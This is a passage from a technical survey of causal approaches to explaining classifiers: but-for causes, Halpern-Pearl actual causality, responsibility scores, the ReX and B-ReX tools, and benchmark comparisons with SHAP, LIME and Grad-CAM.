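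Irreducible rules and but-for causes involve the same features, so both approaches give a score of zero to the same features, but their other scores can differ considerably. In the paper's example, a bank approves anyone who is over 20 and wants the loan for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has a balance above 50,000. The applicant meets all three conditions. The abductive explanations are {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}, so credit and balance each have a responsibility of 1, while age and purpose each have a responsibility of ½.

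Reversing this approval would require breaking all three rules at once. The but-for causes are {Age, Credit, Bank} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}, and every feature has a responsibility of ⅓. Someone asking what secured the loan will prefer the first answer, since the credit score was enough on its own, but the second is needed to explain what would have lost it. The but-for version is more natural when a person wants to reverse a rejection.

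Biradar, Izza and colleagues also report that their scores reveal bias in models built to fool SHAP and LIME. That makes sense, because those models behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME average over, while a guarantee has to hold for every input.

In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) weight but-for causes instead of counting them all equally. Each cause's weight is the number of inputs that differ from the original in exactly that cause's features and flip the output. In their example, three features have the causes {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, so every unweighted index gives them the same score. One input flips the output through the first cause, four through the second and two through the third. With those weights, the Shapley-based scores for features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.83, 0.50 and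 1.00.

Although the formula uses the Shapley value, it just divides each cause's weight equally among the cause's members. If all causes had equal weight, the formula would give the Deegan-Packel index, up to a constant. For decision trees, the formula takes polynomial time to compute, which is an advance on the other indices.

However, the weights don't measure how likely a change is. They treat the features as independent and count every input equally, including those no applicant could submit. A feature with a thousand values can therefore gain weight just because the form records it finely. Weighting by the data would fix that, but it would also bring back the dependence on other applicants that taking the maximum had removed.

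## Explanations defined by actual causality

The indices of Biradar and colleagues count but-for causes, which don't single out the throw that broke the bottle in the case of Suzy and Billy. Halpern and Pearl developed the theory of actual causality to handle such cases, and Hana Chockler's group at King's College London has since used it to build software that explains image classifiers.

### Holding some facts fixed

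Two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. Neither match is a but-for cause by itself, because the forest would have burned without it. Removing both matches would have saved the forest, so the pair is a but-for cause and each match is part of that cause.

Applied to the two throws, the same test also names the pair, although only Suzy's rock hit the bottle. Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to hold some facts fixed while changing the suspected cause. In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

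1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. Some other value of X would have prevented the outcome, with some set W of other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the second condition.

If W is empty, this is the but-for test. In the bottle example, W contains the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. With that held fixed, the bottle would not have broken if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws.

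Holding facts fixed does not make either arsonist a cause on their own. The second arsonist did drop a match, and with that fact fixed the forest burns whatever the first arsonist does, so the cause is still the pair. Halpern and Pearl's original 2005 definition also let the variables in W take values they did not actually have. Under that definition, the second match can be set to not dropped, so the first counts as a cause on its own.

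The 2015 definition also identifies the cause in the case of Alice, whom a bank rejected for being a woman without checking her credit, which was bad. Urbaniak and colleagues hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check. A man who had not failed a check would have got the loan, so her gender is an actual cause of the rejection. Her bad credit is not an actual cause under any choice of W, the set of variables held fixed. This reasoning requires access to a variable inside the bank's program.

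Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility (2004) turns these verdicts into numbers. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change for the outcome to depend on the variable being scored. Each arsonist gets ½. Suzy gets 1, because Billy's miss is held fixed and no other variable has to change. A later version divides 1 by the number of variables in the cause plus the number in W, which lowers Suzy's score to ½.

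### What the listener already knows

Whether a cause explains anything depends on what the listener knows. Halpern therefore defines an explanation relative to a set K of situations that the listener considers possible. X = x explains an outcome if:

- setting X = x produces the outcome in every situation in K;
- whenever X = x and the outcome occur together in K, some part of X = x belongs to an actual cause;
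- no smaller part of X = x would do;
- X = x and the outcome do occur together somewhere in K.

Someone who knows that one match is enough to burn the forest, but doesn't know who dropped one, can accept "the first arsonist dropped a match" as an explanation. If they think the forest may have been damp enough to need two matches, the explanation has to include both arsonists.

These requirements are strict, so Halpern also allows partial explanations with a goodness (α, β). α is the probability that part of X = x belongs to an actual cause, given that X = x and the outcome both occurred. β is the probability that setting X = x produces the outcome. If K consists of the bank's applicants, "the balance was low" explains a rejection with goodness (1, 1), while "the credit score was good" has goodness (0, 0.5).

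Mothilal and colleagues used a simplified version of this definition to test LIME and SHAP, and required part of the explanation to be a cause by itself. This requirement lowers α for the low balance to 0.2, the same as Pearl's probability of necessity.

### A classifier with two layers

Chockler and Halpern's *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) applies the full definition to neural networks. It treats the classifier as a two-layer causal model in which the pixels determine the output and no pixel affects another. An explanation can then be a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classification the same when the other pixels take different values.

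Their first theorem shows that in such a model, if a minimal set of pixels guarantees the label and some other image would get a different label, then part of the set belongs to an actual cause, so there is no need to search for actual causes separately. This is because a smallest set of changes that would alter the label is a but-for cause, and it must include at least one of the explanation's pixels, since leaving them all unchanged would preserve the label.

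The theorem can fail if one input affects another. Suppose A copies B, and the outcome occurs if either is 1. When both are 1, A = 1 guarantees the outcome but is not part of any actual cause, because B = 1 is a cause by itself.

A second theorem shows that the conditions of Mothilal and colleagues are enough for a partial explanation, but Chockler and Halpern argue that they are too demanding. If any one of three voters can elect a candidate, each vote for the candidate explains the victory by Halpern's definition, while the simplified version accepts only all three votes together. Images often have several explanations in the same way. A cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws.

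A limitation of the two-layer model is that it has no variables between the pixels and the output, so holding other pixels at their actual values adds nothing, and the actual causes are exactly the but-for causes. Explaining the classifier therefore doesn't use the feature that distinguishes Halpern and Pearl's theory and lets it identify Suzy's throw, rather than Billy's, as the cause.

### Explaining why a scan shows no tumour

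Many explanation tools look for evidence that something is present, but a doctor may need to know why a classifier reported "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern argue that the same definition covers this case. The explanation is a set of pixels that makes "no tumour" very likely and includes some pixels that would have to change for the label to become "tumour".

Rare events can make a single irrelevant pixel look like an excellent explanation. If only one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, fixing almost any single pixel leaves about 99% of scans with the label "no tumour". The proposed solution is to calculate the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and to require α and β very close to 1. The explanation must then include pixels from all the likely tumour sites.

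They also suggest lowering β, or restricting K, to focus on the most suspicious regions, as a radiologist might. These options are sensible, but they make the explanation depend largely on the user's choice of patients and thresholds. The proposal is also untested. Existing tools build explanations by ranking pixels, and no obvious ranking exists when a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain.

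### How ReX works

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, present ReX, a tool that needs only the classifier's outputs. By default it works as follows:

1. Cut the image into four random rectangles.
2. Run the classifier with each combination of rectangles masked.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1/(k + 1). Here k is the smallest number of other rectangles one can mask so that the label survives, but changes if this rectangle disappears too.
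4. Take the smallest combination that keeps the label, cut its rectangles into four, and repeat. If the label needs two rectangles, keep one visible while cutting up the other. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat the process from 20 random starting cuts, and add up each pixel's share of responsibility.
6. Starting from a fully masked image, restore pixels from the highest-ranked down until the original label returns. The restored pixels are the explanation.

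The last step guarantees a sufficient explanation, but not a minimal one. The number of queries grows at most linearly with the number of pixels.

Step 3 does not match the paper's definition of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the pixel. If both left-hand rectangles are needed for the label, each has responsibility ½ under the definition, as in the paper's worked example. Under the rule in step 3, each has responsibility 1, because masking either one immediately changes the label. If either rectangle is enough alone, each has responsibility 1 under the definition and ½ under the rule. The two can therefore rank pixels differently, because the definition is based on sufficient sets and the rule on but-for causes.

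The proof linking ReX's definition to actual causality shows that a set of pixels is an explanation exactly when masking them is an actual cause of the fully masked image not having the label. This is a legitimate causal claim, but it concerns what would restore the label to a blank image, not what would remove it from the original. A set can also pass this test even if revealing more of the original image would remove the label. An earlier version by Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025) took K to be all partial coverings of the image. With that K, Halpern's definition would rule out such sets.

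### ReX compared with other tools

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with seven or eight other methods on three networks (ResNet50, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt) and four data sets (ImageNet, VOC2012, ECSSD and "Photobombing"). They made Photobombing by covering parts of ImageNet pictures without changing the label. To compare explanation sizes, they applied step 6 of ReX to every method's ranking.

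This table shows the main results for ResNet50 on ImageNet. The researchers divided the insertion and deletion scores by the network's confidence in the whole image, so insertion scores can exceed 1.

| Method | Share of image in explanation | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
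| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 0.25 | 0.26 |

ReX produced the smallest explanations in all 12 combinations of network and data set. On Photobombing with ResNet50, 97% of its explanation lay outside the covered area, compared with 92% for the next best method. ReX took about six seconds per image, while Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal layers, took about four.

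The paper's claim that ReX performs best on insertion is too broad. ReX had the best insertion score in seven of the 12 combinations, and LIME scored higher on all four data sets with the vision transformer. On ECSSD, where people had outlined the main object, other methods kept a larger share of their explanations inside the outline on every network.

ReX never had the best deletion score, and Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor measure. In one picture of a starfish, four separate regions are each enough for the label. Removing the best region leaves three others, so the network's confidence stays high even if the ranking is good. The argument is sound if the goal is to find a sufficient set. Deletion tests check but-for dependence instead, and removing the label requires disrupting every sufficient set at once.

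The size comparison, for its part, favours ReX, the only one of these methods that ranks pixels in order to find small sufficient sets.

### Boolean formulas with exact answers

Exact responsibilities can be calculated for a short logical formula, but not for a photograph. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) uses such formulas to create reference answers. It extends an earlier benchmark that counted an input as relevant only if it was decisive. In "true or true", neither input is decisive, just as neither arsonist is, but the new reference gives each a responsibility of ½.

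If each variable appears only once in a formula, two passes are enough to find each variable's responsibility. The first pass works upwards and counts how many inputs must change to flip each part of the formula. The second works downwards and adds up the changes needed elsewhere before a given input becomes decisive. In "false and (false and false)", all three inputs must change, so each has a responsibility of ⅓. For other formulas, the researchers checked the whole truth table, which takes exponential time.

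They compared each tool's scores with the reference using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two lists of proportions p and q, with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The divergence is 0 for identical lists. For our loan applicant, the reference is 0 for the credit score and 1 for the balance. With absolute scores and base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.05 for marginal SHAP, 0.14 for conditional SHAP, and 0.15 for LIME with σ = 1.

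The test used ten random formulas of each size from three to ten variables, in two families. One family used only "and" and "or", and the other also used "not" and "exclusive or". For each formula, the researchers trained a neural network to perfect accuracy and explained its output for every possible input. The new tool in the comparison was B-ReX, a version of ReX that masks blocks of variables by marking them "unassigned" and then subdivides the responsible blocks. These are the average divergences for ten variables:

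| Tool | "And" and "or" only | All operators |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency (the plain gradient) | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input × gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

B-ReX had the lowest divergence at every size in both families. But the plain gradient did better in one test that repeated the earlier benchmark, with a formula joining two "exclusive or" terms by "and". Its top features matched the relevant ones 77% of the time, compared with 64% for B-ReX.

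Comparing explanations with the exact reference is an advance on judging them by eye, but it measures agreement with one definition of cause. B-ReX, unlike Shapley values, was designed to approximate that definition. In the loan example, marginal SHAP has a divergence of 0.05 even when calculated exactly, because it averages effects that don't count towards responsibility. The results are therefore better evidence that B-ReX approximates responsibility well than that the other tools misdescribe the networks. They also provide little evidence about larger problems, where the exact reference takes too much computation.

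### The cost of finding causes

Checking whether a candidate is a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition is D^P-complete. Roughly, the check combines a computationally hard search for a change that prevents the outcome with a hard proof that no smaller cause exists. The same check under the original definition belongs to a class of problems that experts believe is harder.

In ReX's two-layer model, one query shows whether a given set of pixels restores the label, so the search is no longer needed. Chockler and colleagues prove that checking an explanation in this model is still co-NP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, because it requires showing that no smaller set would also restore the label.

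Exact methods can handle richer causal models only when the models are small. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first algorithm that provably lists every actual cause of an event and nothing else. The algorithm works backwards from the outcome that did not happen to find the combinations of values that could have produced it. In tests on random models with yes-or-no variables, it was practical for up to 15 variables.

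Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with sampling. Their probabilistic causal impact (PCI) measures how often a random choice of facts to hold fixed makes the outcome depend on a feature, whereas Halpern's definition requires that at least one choice does. For each sample, they draw a set of features to change, alternative values for those features, and a set of facts to hold fixed. They then run the causal model with the actual values and again with the alternatives. In the yes-or-no case, the score counts how often the outcome occurs in the first run but not in the second.

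One test of PCI uses a version of Alice's bank that checks 20% of women and 90% of men, with occasional exceptions to the check's result.

| Score for Alice's rejection | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| PCI, with nothing held fixed | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| PCI, with the result of the check held fixed half the time | 0.263 | 0.199 |

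Only the last row ranks gender first, which matches common sense. The published PCI scores include one more factor of ⅔ than the definition calls for, but this affects both features equally. More importantly, the ranking depends on how often the samples hold the check fixed, and credit comes first again if they do so less than about 16% of the time. The analyst has to choose that frequency because the definition of actual cause does not specify it.

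Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a feature's score is above zero exactly when the feature is an actual cause. In their benchmark, exact enumeration timed out at 17 variables, while PCI kept working up to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables and was correct 85% of the time at 89. They acknowledge that sampling can miss a rare combination of facts, and that finding one takes as much computation as enumeration in the worst case. PCI also needs a full causal model, so query access is not enough.

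### Masking values and independent pixels

Like deletion scores, ReX's explanations depend on what replaces the masked pixels. If the classifier gives the fully masked image the original label, the explanation is the empty set. For our rejected applicant, replacement values of (1, 1) give the explanation "low balance". Any other values give the empty set, because the model also rejects an applicant with those values.

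Abductive explanations instead require the label to stay the same whatever values the other pixels take. Chockler and colleagues reject this requirement because it gives much less intuitive results for images. Their choice makes the explanations smaller, but guarantees the label for only one replacement of the other pixels.

Researchers disagree about whether pixels are causally independent. Chockler and Halpern assume that they are for simplicity, but say that this generally fails in practice because a cat's ear in one place makes an eye below it likely. Chockler and colleagues reply that covering the ear does not change the pixels that show the eye, and that the two are only correlated.

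Pixels are independent as inputs to a program, even though the things they depict depend on one another. Chockler and colleagues say in their 2025 version that independence fails for tabular data, but the entries on a loan form are as independent as pixels if the question is only about the bank's program.
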